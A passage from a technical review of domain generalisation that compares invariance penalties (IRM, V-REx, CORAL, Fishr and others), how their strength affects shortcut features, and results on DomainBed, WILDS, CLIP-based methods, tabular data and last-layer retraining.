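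The useful range also depends on weight decay, a setting unrelated to invariance. Reducing the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01 shifts the range from 6.3–24 to about 64–250. An invariance weight copied from another project can therefore fall outside this range.

Even inside the range, the penalty weakens the stable feature. Wang and colleagues derive the loading at every strength:

$$|\beta|=\frac{|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda\gamma)}}{m},$$

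or zero if this is negative. They compare this penalty with one that acts on the finished loading, $\tfrac{\lambda\gamma}{2}(w\theta)^2$, and gives $|\beta|=(|a|-\mu)/(m+\lambda\gamma)$. The table applies both formulas to the first example, with $m=1$ for both features and each feature treated separately.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Shortcut, penalty on $w^2$ | Stable feature, penalty on $w^2$ | Shortcut, penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ | Stable feature, penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ |
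|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 6.3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

With the penalty on $w^2$, the best strength is just above 6.3, which removes the shortcut but leaves the stable feature with more than half its original loading. The penalty on $(w\theta)^2$ never removes either feature. At first it shrinks the shortcut much faster than the stable feature, but the shortcut's loading never falls below 17.5% of the stable feature's. Beyond a certain strength, it mostly shrinks both features and barely changes their mix in the predictions.

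### Which penalties remove a feature and which only shrink it

Existing methods resemble one or the other of these two penalties. Matching a feature's mean across environments compares averages of $wX$ and squares the difference, so the penalty grows with $w^2$. IRMv1 squares a slope that is proportional to $w\theta$ when the loading is small, so its penalty grows with $w^2\theta^2$. V-REx behaves like IRMv1, because the losses in different environments differ by amounts proportional to $w\theta$, and the variance squares them. (For V-REx, this assumes that predicting zero gives the same loss in every environment.)

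The difference matters most when the model barely uses the feature. If both weights are 0.01, then $w^2$ is $10^{-4}$ and $w^2\theta^2$ is $10^{-8}$, while the gain from using the feature is $10^{-4}a$. A penalty based on $w^2\theta^2$ is then too small to stop the feature from growing.

Wang and colleagues expand the objectives of more than a dozen methods in this way and predict how each affects a shortcut as its strength increases.

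| Methods | What they do | Predicted effect on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Mean matching, Gaussian MMD, CORAL with means included | Match feature distributions | Removed at a finite strength |
| IGA | Penalises differences between the environments' loss gradients | Removed at a finite strength |
| CORAL with covariances only, Fishr, V-REx | Match covariances, the spread of gradients, or losses | Shrinks steadily but never disappears |
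| IRMv1 | Penalises the slope of the loss | Shrinks unevenly, with possible sudden drops at large strengths |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to environments with higher loss | Shrinks, then may level off above zero |
| Adversarial training | Trains against a discriminator | Unstable, with large differences between runs |
| Fish, MLDG | Reward gradients that agree across environments | Shrinks at first, then training becomes unstable |
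| ERM, Mixup | No invariance penalty; Mixup blends pairs of examples | No systematic effect |

GroupDRO may level off because a shortcut that helps in every training environment, as colour does, still helps under any weighting of them.

The first row applies only if the shortcut's distribution differs between environments, because matching methods can't otherwise remove the shortcut at any finite strength. In the coloured digits, colour has the same distribution in every environment. V-REx and IRMv1 do penalise reliance on colour, but in this model they can't remove it entirely.

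To test the thresholds, Wang and colleagues trained single-feature models at many strengths and estimated where the loading reached zero, without using their formula to choose or fit the points. They discarded 24 of 52 settings because too few strengths gave a loading clearly above zero. They plotted estimates for 20 of the remaining 28, and these lie close to the predicted values. In models with several features, the methods mostly followed the predicted patterns, and networks with one to three hidden layers showed similar patterns at different strengths.

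Training also slows near a threshold. The number of steps the model needs to settle is inversely proportional to the distance from the threshold, and the measured step counts were within 0.6% of the prediction. A run with a fixed number of steps can therefore end with some of the shortcut remaining, even though the penalty is strong enough to remove it eventually.

### Chance differences make stable features look unstable

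Sampling noise, which also causes problems for IRM's exact constraint, distorts these sensitivities because even a stable feature's average differs slightly between finite samples.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect in four simulated environments with a stable feature ($a=0.6$), a shortcut ($a=0.8$ on average, reversed in the test environments) and four features of pure noise. They used 256 or 8,192 samples per environment and a weight decay of 0.2. The table gives the sensitivities detectable by mean matching, averaged over five datasets, and the thresholds calculated from the formula.

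| Samples per environment | Apparent sensitivity of the stable feature | Strength that removes the stable feature | Apparent sensitivity of the shortcut | Strength that removes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.029 | about 56 | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| 8,192 | 0.0005 | about 3,000 | 5.3 | 0.56 |

(The thresholds treat each feature separately. With both present, the shortcut should vanish slightly earlier, because the stable feature already explains part of the label.)

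With more data, the penalty strength at which the stable feature disappears rises more than fiftyfold, while the strength that removes the shortcut hardly changes. In the trained models too, the stable feature was weakened at lower strengths with 256 samples than with 8,192. A penalty that used the true sensitivities, which are unavailable in practice, kept the stable feature at every strength tested. The range of useful strengths is wide even with 256 samples, but mainly because this shortcut's average changes so much between environments.

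A second experiment applied the same idea to images. The stable feature was the shape of an MNIST digit, with a quarter of the labels flipped as in the coloured digits. The shortcut was a bright marker in the corner, which matched the label 83% to 87% of the time in four training environments and 15% of the time in the test environments. The share of images with the marker also varied across the training environments, from 43% to 57%. Without this second difference, mean matching would have had little effect.

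In one version, all four environments contained the same digits with the same flipped labels, and only the markers differed. In the other, each environment had its own digits, matched in number and average appearance. The table shows the marker's effect on the model's scores relative to ERM. The other two columns give the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random example with label 1 above a random example with the other label. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Because a quarter of the labels are flipped, a model that uses shape perfectly gets about 0.75 in the test environments.

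| Digits in the four environments | Method and strength | Effect of the marker | AUC for the true digit class, marker averaged out | AUC in the test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | ERM | 100% | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Identical | Mean matching, 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Identical | V-REx, 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Identical | Fishr, 30,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.978 | 0.735 |
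| Different | ERM | 100% | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx, 1,000 | 8.8% | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr, 1,000,000 | 15% | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different | Fishr, 10,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.914 | 0.543 |

With identical digits, three quite different methods removed almost all of the marker's effect without visibly reducing the use of shape. With different digits, none of the reported strengths brought test performance close to 0.75. V-REx's five runs at a strength of 1,000 ranged from 0.505 to 0.637. Increasing Fishr's strength tenfold removed most of the remaining marker effect but also damaged the use of shape, so test performance didn't improve.

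The V-REx result seems surprising, because the marker has less than a tenth of its original effect and the model ranks digits well when the marker is averaged out. Wang and colleagues explain that the penalty also shrank the differences in score between digits, so the small remaining marker effect could still change the order of many images. The same limitation appears in the right-hand half of the table of loadings, where the shortcut never becomes negligible next to the stable feature.

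The version with different digits is closer to practice, since different hospitals rarely have X-rays of the same patients. But it also had only a quarter as many training images per environment, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of different images from that of smaller samples. Wang and colleagues also picked the strengths in the table from a long series. A learner without images from the test environments would have had to choose a strength without knowing how well it worked there.

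### Two features that are stable only together

So far each feature has had its own sensitivity, but two unstable features can combine into a stable one. Suppose that one measurement from an image is tissue brightness, which reflects both the disease and the scanner's settings, and that another is the brightness of an empty corner, which reflects only the settings. Each changes from scanner to scanner, but subtracting the second from the first cancels the scanner's contribution. Wang and colleagues built such a pair, with signs chosen so that the features have to be added:

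$$X_1=0.6\,Y+\zeta+\text{noise},\qquad X_2=-\zeta+\text{noise},$$

where $\zeta$ differs between environments. They added an independent shortcut $X_3$ with a task signal of 0.75, which reverses in the test environments.

A penalty that treats features one at a time finds $X_1$ and $X_2$ sensitive to the environment and suppresses both. In the experiment, it destroyed the stable combination along with the shortcut. The alternative penalises how the predictor as a whole responds to the environment:

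$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big[(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2+\beta_3^2\big].$$

This is zero when the two loadings are equal and the shortcut's loading is zero, so the model can keep the sum $X_1+X_2$ at any strength of invariance. In the experiment, the model kept the sum, dropped the shortcut, and predicted better in the test environments. None of the standard methods did this consistently.

However, Wang and colleagues wrote this penalty using their knowledge of how they generated the data. They point out that a few training environments don't determine the true sensitivities without further assumptions. As in the earlier example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, a sum that is stable across the training environments can still reverse in a new one.

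### More environments and a sweep on pictures

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of environments and the strength of invariance. They rotated the coloured digits by different angles and varied how reliably colour predicted the label across environments. The total number of training images stayed the same. In the test environment, colour was unrelated to the label, so a model that relies on colour would get 50% accuracy, while one that relies on shape could get up to 75%. The table shows test accuracy for CORAL.

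| Penalty strength | 3 environments | 9 environments | 17 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 72.0% | 69.4% |
| 100 | 50.8% | 70.1% | 66.5% |
| 500 | 50.8% | 64.9% | 59.8% |

With three environments, the network did not learn to use shape at any penalty strength. Accuracy rose sharply with more environments, but it was lower under stronger penalties. The gap between the weakest and strongest penalties widened from 7 points with nine environments to almost 10 with seventeen. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to invariance itself. They prove that requiring exact class-conditional invariance across more environments can reduce but never increase the information that the best representation contains about the label.

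Sampling noise could produce the same pattern. The total number of images was fixed, so each environment had little more than half as many images when there were seventeen environments as when there were nine, and chance differences between environments were larger. The rise in accuracy isn't clear evidence that the penalty helps, either. Adding environments in which colour is unreliable also makes colour a worse cue in the pooled data, which could raise accuracy even without a penalty. The weakest penalty tested was 1, so there is no run without a penalty to check this against.

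The same researchers also varied the strength of an invariance penalty on PACS, the collection of pictures in four styles, with three styles for training and one as the target. The penalty compares the features of each class between every pair of training styles, so it aims for class-conditional invariance. They measured how much the features still differed between styles, how often a separate classifier could identify the style from the features within a class, and the model's accuracy on the target style.

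| Penalty strength | Difference between styles within a class | Accuracy in identifying the training style | Accuracy on the target style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

Each increase in strength reduced the information about style, but target accuracy peaked at a strength of 0.01 and then dropped sharply. The features at that peak were still far from invariant, since the separate classifier identified the style 89.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three styles. The gain of 2.5 points therefore came with only a small loss of style information. The gain is larger than the reported variation between runs, but it comes from a single split of the data, and the best of the six strengths was identified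 from the target accuracies themselves.

The measured difference between styles is also a poor guide to what the features contain. When the invariance strength rose from 0 to 0.001, the difference halved, but the accuracy in identifying the style fell by less than a point. Shrinking all the features could produce this result, because it brings the styles closer together without removing any information.

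PACS has no deliberately planted shortcut, so we can't tell from the sweep what the network stopped using at a strength of 0.01, or whether it was a shortcut. The collapse at a strength of 10 is easier to interpret. The model's accuracy on the target pictures was barely above the 14% expected from guessing among seven kinds of object, and the separate classifier was also close to guessing, as we would expect if the features had become nearly the same for every picture.

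## Benchmark comparisons on photographs, medical images and tabular data

Researchers test methods on natural data, such as photographs and hospital scans, by leaving an environment out of training and comparing each method's accuracy in that environment with ERM's. Invariance methods have rarely beaten ERM by much. This is weaker evidence against them if the datasets lack shortcuts that fail in the left-out environment, and researchers disagree about whether such shortcuts are present.

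### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, but they had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods under identical conditions, using a test suite they had built called DomainBed. Its seven datasets are the coloured digits, rotated digits, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (a larger set of pictures in several styles). They left out each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

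Researchers must also choose among the 20 settings. The usual rule is to pick the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. A stricter rule is to hold out each training environment in turn and pick the settings that do best on average in the held-out environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also picked settings using images from the test environment, which nobody could do in practice but which indicates how much a better choice might improve accuracy. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for ERM and the five methods that aim for some kind of invariance.

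| Method | Invariance it aims for | Chosen on held-out training images | Chosen on a held-out training environment | Chosen on test-environment images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | predictive | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | marginal | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | marginal | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training | marginal | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
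| Adversarial training within classes | class-conditional | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three selection rules. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from the coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM. With the usual selection rule, IRM was one point behind ERM overall, mostly because it scored 5.5 points lower on DomainNet.

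ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found in earlier papers, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS. They suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. On the natural datasets, they randomly cropped and flipped the images, varied the colours, and turned a tenth of them grey. They describe augmentation as a way to remove features, because a network trained on the same object in many colours learns to rely less on colour. Their ERM baseline therefore already had some invariance built in, so the comparison measures only what a penalty based on environment labels adds to that, not whether invariance helps at all.

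The choice of settings could matter more than the choice of method. On Terra Incognita, ERM's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7% when the settings were the best ones for the test environment, whereas the best of the other eight methods beat ERM by only 2.1 points under the usual rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. (The criterion of Ye and colleagues, which counts variation as well as validation accuracy, is one such rule.)

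*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests why invariance methods look better on artificial tasks. In the coloured digits and Waterbirds, the shortcut is simple and changes a lot between environments, which suits methods that compare averages or groups. Shifts like those in DomainBed can be subtle and involve many features at once. But IRM's advantage can be small even on an artificial task. In the paper's version of the coloured digits, IRM beat ERM by 3 percentage points with 500 training images and by 1 point with 2,000, both about as large as the variation between runs.

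### Tumours at a new hospital

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned some of their own datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label a few. They suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets of this more practical kind. The environments include hospitals, wildlife cameras, countries and families of molecules. Some datasets have far more environments than the picture collections, with over 200 cameras or over 40,000 molecular core structures in the training data.

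The hospital task, Camelyon17, has only five environments. Each of its 455,954 images is a 96-by-96-pixel square from a microscope scan of lymph-node tissue, taken from a patient whose breast cancer may have spread. The model must decide whether the square contains tumour tissue. Half of the images do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The training and test images come from different hospitals. Laboratories stain tissue to make its structures visible, and earlier work on similar images suggests staining differences are the main source of variation between hospitals. Patients and scanners may also differ.

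In theory, identifying tumours in tissue slides from different hospitals is a favourable case for invariance. The tumour causes the tissue's appearance, so by Wang and Veitch's argument the representation should have class-conditional invariance. Both classes are equally common, so such a representation could keep the same readout at every hospital. The training hospitals also stain their slides differently, so a method has some evidence of what to ignore. However, Koh and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way did substantially worse in new environments on all ten datasets, and that a gap remained with existing methods for handling such shifts.

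The results on Camelyon17 are also unusually erratic. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a range of networks and simpler models on this dataset. Models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Large differences remained after averaging each model over ten runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation without eliminating it. A lead of a few points on this task, such as the random-intercept model might have, is therefore weak evidence of a better model without many repetitions.

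We can't use WILDS to estimate how often a new environment lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets for which it did. They also list datasets they left out because accuracy barely dropped, including driving scenes from different locations and product reviews from different categories.

### Networks that have already seen most styles

The networks in DomainBed had learned general visual features from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers now often start from much larger pretrained models. CLIP learns from hundreds of millions of images with captions and can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". DINOv2 learns from images alone. These models raise accuracy on the benchmarks, but they make it unclear whether the left-out environment is new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of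 Domain Generalization* (2023) pointed out that the standard definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights, which may leak information about the test environment.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, examined this with a version of CLIP trained on 400 million web images. Before any further training, they measured each test image's alignment, which is how closely the network's features for the image matched its features for the name of the correct class. They removed images with very low alignment, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high alignment, which often contained the class name as written text. They then divided the rest into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. The table gives average accuracy on left-out environments from DomainBed's five natural datasets.

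| Method | All images | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Network also trained on the target environment | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

ERM made the pretrained network 6 points worse, presumably because it replaced general features with ones that suited the few training environments. CORAL, the only method in the comparison designed to match features across environments, did slightly worse still. MIRO keeps the network's features close to the pretrained ones, while CLIPood averages the pretrained and newly trained weights and uses CLIP's text features. Neither penalises differences between the training environments.

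The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's designers recommended. DomainBed's ERM and CORAL settings predate CLIP, and gentler training might have preserved more of the pretrained features.

The two right-hand columns help show whether pretraining had already covered the "unseen" environments. On well-aligned images, CLIPood scored 6.3 points below the network trained on the target environment, but on poorly aligned ones it scored 18.7 points below. Much of this shortfall comes from Terra Incognita, without which the gaps are 0.4 and 7.6 points. On that dataset's poorly aligned wildlife photographs, CLIPood scored 19.9% and the network trained on the target environment scored 83.2%, so the images contained enough information to recognise most of the animals, but the methods had failed to learn features that carried over from the other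 cameras.

Teterwak and colleagues also searched the pretraining data for images similar to the test images. Having a close match predicted accuracy only weakly, whereas alignment predicted it strongly. Whether the network learned to connect such pictures with the right word apparently matters more than whether pretraining included a similar picture. Alignment also partly measures how difficult an image is, since poorly aligned images tend to show smaller objects, and even the network trained on the target environment did worse on them.

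In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted a pretrained network's features for PACS in two dimensions. Images of the same class were scattered but connected, including those from the style left out of training. After ordinary training, many images in the middle of the plot were hard to tell apart. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but Wei and colleagues also improved benchmark results by training the network to keep its features close to the pretrained ones while bringing together images of the same class from different environments.

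Later comparisons differ on how much further training helps. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports an average of 70.9% over five datasets for its model-merging method, 8.4 points above CLIP without further training. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a harder baseline, a linear readout trained on the pretrained features. When this baseline was strong, the gains of other leading methods often shrank to almost nothing or became negative, as with MIRO on one network and the RISE method on DINOv2. Only the paper's own method had a clear advantage on every network, a result that would be more convincing from an independent comparison.

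*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that a naive invariance penalty could make CLIP forget what it learned in pretraining, and questions whether current benchmarks are hard enough for CLIP. To reduce the harm that invariance can do, Nguyen and colleagues require it only within subsets of the training environments. Colour, for instance, might be a reliable cue in photographs and paintings but absent from pencil sketches. Their network has several expert parts, each of which matches features only across the environments it serves. They report better results than strong baselines on DomainBed.

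Pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied images may already produce a good deal of invariance, because a network that learns to connect "dog" with photographs, drawings and toys has to find features they all share. So these results show only that penalties computed from about three training environments add little to large-scale pretraining, not that invariance is unimportant.

### Causal and non-causal columns in tables

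Researchers can test the causal version of the argument more directly on tabular data, because features such as age and income are already named columns and don't have to be extracted from pixels. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, ran this test on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they used knowledge of the subject to decide which columns were causes of the label, then compared models that used only those columns with models that used every column.

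The models trained on all the columns were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both the training environments and the new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more than the causal models' did in a new environment. Methods designed to learn causal or invariant predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal columns.

Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ERM often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't determine which features are invariant, and even a correct invariant set may predict the label poorly in a particular new environment. In their skin-cancer model, which illustrates the second reason, using all four features gives a lower error than using only the two causes until the shift reaches about 2.45 times the standard deviation of the noise. We would expect Nastl and Hardt's results if the shifts between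 states or groups of people are usually smaller than that.

The columns chosen as causes may not have been predictively invariant. Surveys rarely record every cause of unemployment, for example, and if an unrecorded cause differs between two states, people with the same recorded causes will have different chances of being unemployed. The study is therefore strong evidence against restricting a model to known causes of the outcome in ordinary tabular problems, but weaker evidence about how well a model would perform with an invariant set of features. The tests also used shifts that actually occurred, whereas the main theoretical argument for causal features concerns the worst shift that could occur.

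### When accuracy rises in both environments

If an informative feature usually remains useful elsewhere, better models of the training data should also be better models of new data. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of environments, they plotted accuracy in the new environment against accuracy on held-out data from the training environment. The points usually lay close to a straight line of the form

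$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{training-environment accuracy}) + b.$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2.

The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a new version of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% for satellite images from later years, judged by accuracy in the worst region. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it explained 88% among pretrained networks and 54% among networks trained from scratch. Changing the size of a network, the length of training or the amount of data mostly moved models along the line. Accuracy was often lower in the new environment, but the models that did best in training also tended to do best there.

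This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, favours informativeness because it suggests that we can often improve performance in a new environment simply by making the model more accurate in the environments we already have. But the line describes only the models that the researchers trained, most of which probably learned similar features. A model that avoided a shortcut they all shared could perform much better in a new environment than the line predicts. Miller and colleagues say it is unclear whether raising accuracy in existing environments is the only or best way to do better in new ones.

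#### A weakened shortcut can still help

A line can also appear when models rely on a shortcut. Suppose that in training, a stable feature and a shortcut each have mean 1 for one label and −1 for the other, with independent noise of variance 1. In the new environment, the stable feature is unchanged, but the shortcut's means are multiplied by some factor. The table compares a readout that uses only the stable feature with one that adds the two features.

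| Factor for the shortcut in the new environment | Accuracy with the stable feature only | Accuracy with both features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

If the shortcut keeps more than about 41% of its strength, the model that relies on it performs better in both environments. A comparison in such an environment would therefore make an invariance method look worse than that model, even if the method had successfully removed the shortcut.

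In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive the conditions under which a change of environment reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They find that most leading benchmark datasets still have this pattern, and they consider such datasets unsuitable for testing protection against shortcuts. They recommend looking for data from before and after a natural upheaval, such as a pandemic, that could change the relation between a shortcut and the label.

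Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise a collapsed lung in X-rays that had learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If another hospital's archive also contains many treated patients, the tubes will help the model there too, and a test on that archive will not reveal the problem. The model becomes dangerous when doctors use it on undiagnosed patients, because they have no tube.

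The argument is a sound criticism of the tests, but it doesn't establish how often shortcuts reverse or disappear in practice. If a model will be used in new hospitals that resemble those in the benchmark, accuracy on the line makes the more informative model the better choice. If researchers kept only the datasets on which more accurate models do worse in new environments, they would get a good test of protection against shortcuts but a poor estimate of how much that protection helps on average.

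### What an average can hide

An overall upward trend can also hide groups of images with a downward trend. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. They then used an optimisation procedure to select a group of images on which models with higher accuracy in the training environments did worse, and checked whether the pattern also held for models not used in the selection. The table gives the largest groups they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

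| Test environment | Images in the group | Share of the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, one left-out collection | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, one left-out location | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 250 | 6% |

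For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the test images and −0.60 within the selected group. Models that performed better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs and on those with an enlarged central chest area. In the wildlife photographs, the procedure selected pictures with partly hidden animals or infrared lighting and left out clear daytime pictures of centred bobcats.

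Random groups of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlation. A shortcut could explain it, but so could wrong labels, because a better model is more likely to disagree with them. Teterwak and colleagues removed 12% of VLCS because wrong labels were so common among images with very low alignment. Differences in labelling rules could have the same effect. In the earlier example of two hospitals with different cut-offs for pneumonia, a model that learns hospital A's rule more precisely contradicts hospital B more often about patients between the two cut-offs. Wrong labels and different rules could account for part of the selected groups, though probably not for all of them.

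Salaudeen and colleagues list Camelyon17 among the datasets with an upward overall trend, although Miller and colleagues had presented it as an exception. They differ at least partly because Salaudeen and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line, whereas most of the lines that impressed Miller and colleagues had correlations above 0.9.

Averaging over environments can be just as misleading. In DomainBed, ERM's average accuracy on the coloured digits is 52.0%, which is close to chance, but its accuracy in each environment is far from that. When the reversed environment is left out of training, the best rule for the training data follows colour and scores 10%, as before. When either of the other two is left out, colour is nearly useless in the pooled training data, so the best rule follows shape and scores 75%. These three scores average 53%. *Target Conditioned Representation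 Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports this pattern for its baseline methods, which did well in two environments and badly in the reversed one. Adding another environment in which colour matched the label 70% of the time didn't fix this. Adding one in which colour was also reversed brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because the training data then always included a reversal.

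Some of the WILDS datasets score a model by its performance on the worst group instead of its average performance. In Koh and colleagues' example from the satellite images, a model has 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its score is 32.8%.

A separate score for each environment still doesn't measure how informative or invariant a model's features are. Two models could both have 95% accuracy at the training hospitals and 60% at a new one, but for different reasons. The first may have learned features that no longer separate tumours from healthy tissue under the new hospital's stain, in which case it needs better features. The second may have features that still separate them but a final classifier that draws the boundary in the wrong place, which a few labelled images from the new hospital might be enough to correct. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*,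 Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) criticise standard evaluations for hiding such differences and propose splitting a model's error into parts with different causes.

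## Inspections of trained networks: which property was missing

To find out why a model fails in a new environment, researchers can freeze its representation and train a new readout on data from that environment, or on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy rises sharply, the representation already contained the necessary information and the original readout relied on the wrong features. If accuracy stays low, the representation lacked that information or held it in a form that the new readout couldn't use. The new readout is usually linear, because a very flexible one could in effect learn new features.

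The new readout learns from data that the original model didn't have. A good result therefore shows that the representation contained the information, but not that a learner could have found the right readout without that data.

### Birds on grey backgrounds

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used this test on Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training birds appear on the wrong background. They trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on several versions of the data, then tested each network on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on plain grey. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group, where a group is a combination of bird type and background (or just a bird type, for the grey images).

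| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that never saw a mismatched background did badly on ordinary images, but it recognised birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. All the networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many birds, so the network may have had some of this ability before it was trained on Waterbirds.

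Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded each network's readout and trained a new one on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. They compared the result with GroupDRO, which trains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | ERM, worst group | New readout, worst group | GroupDRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
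| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | toxic comment | mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

On three of the four datasets, training a new readout worked about as well as retraining the whole network, so the ERM features were informative enough and the readout had caused most of the failure. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, because the shortcut helps on the common groups.

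Some features were missing, though. Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and, below it, a harder picture that determined the label. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the network misclassified every image in the worst mismatched group. A new readout could still recover the lower picture if that picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, a new readout came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of picture.

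Retraining the readout also had a limited effect on an ImageNet network's preference for texture over shape. On images where the two conflict, the original network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the readout on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### A readout that has seen the new environment

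Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test on DomainBed's image datasets, which have no deliberately planted shortcuts. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on all but one environment and froze its features. Then, in a procedure they call "cheating", they trained a linear readout on examples from every environment, including the one left out, and tested it on other images from that environment.

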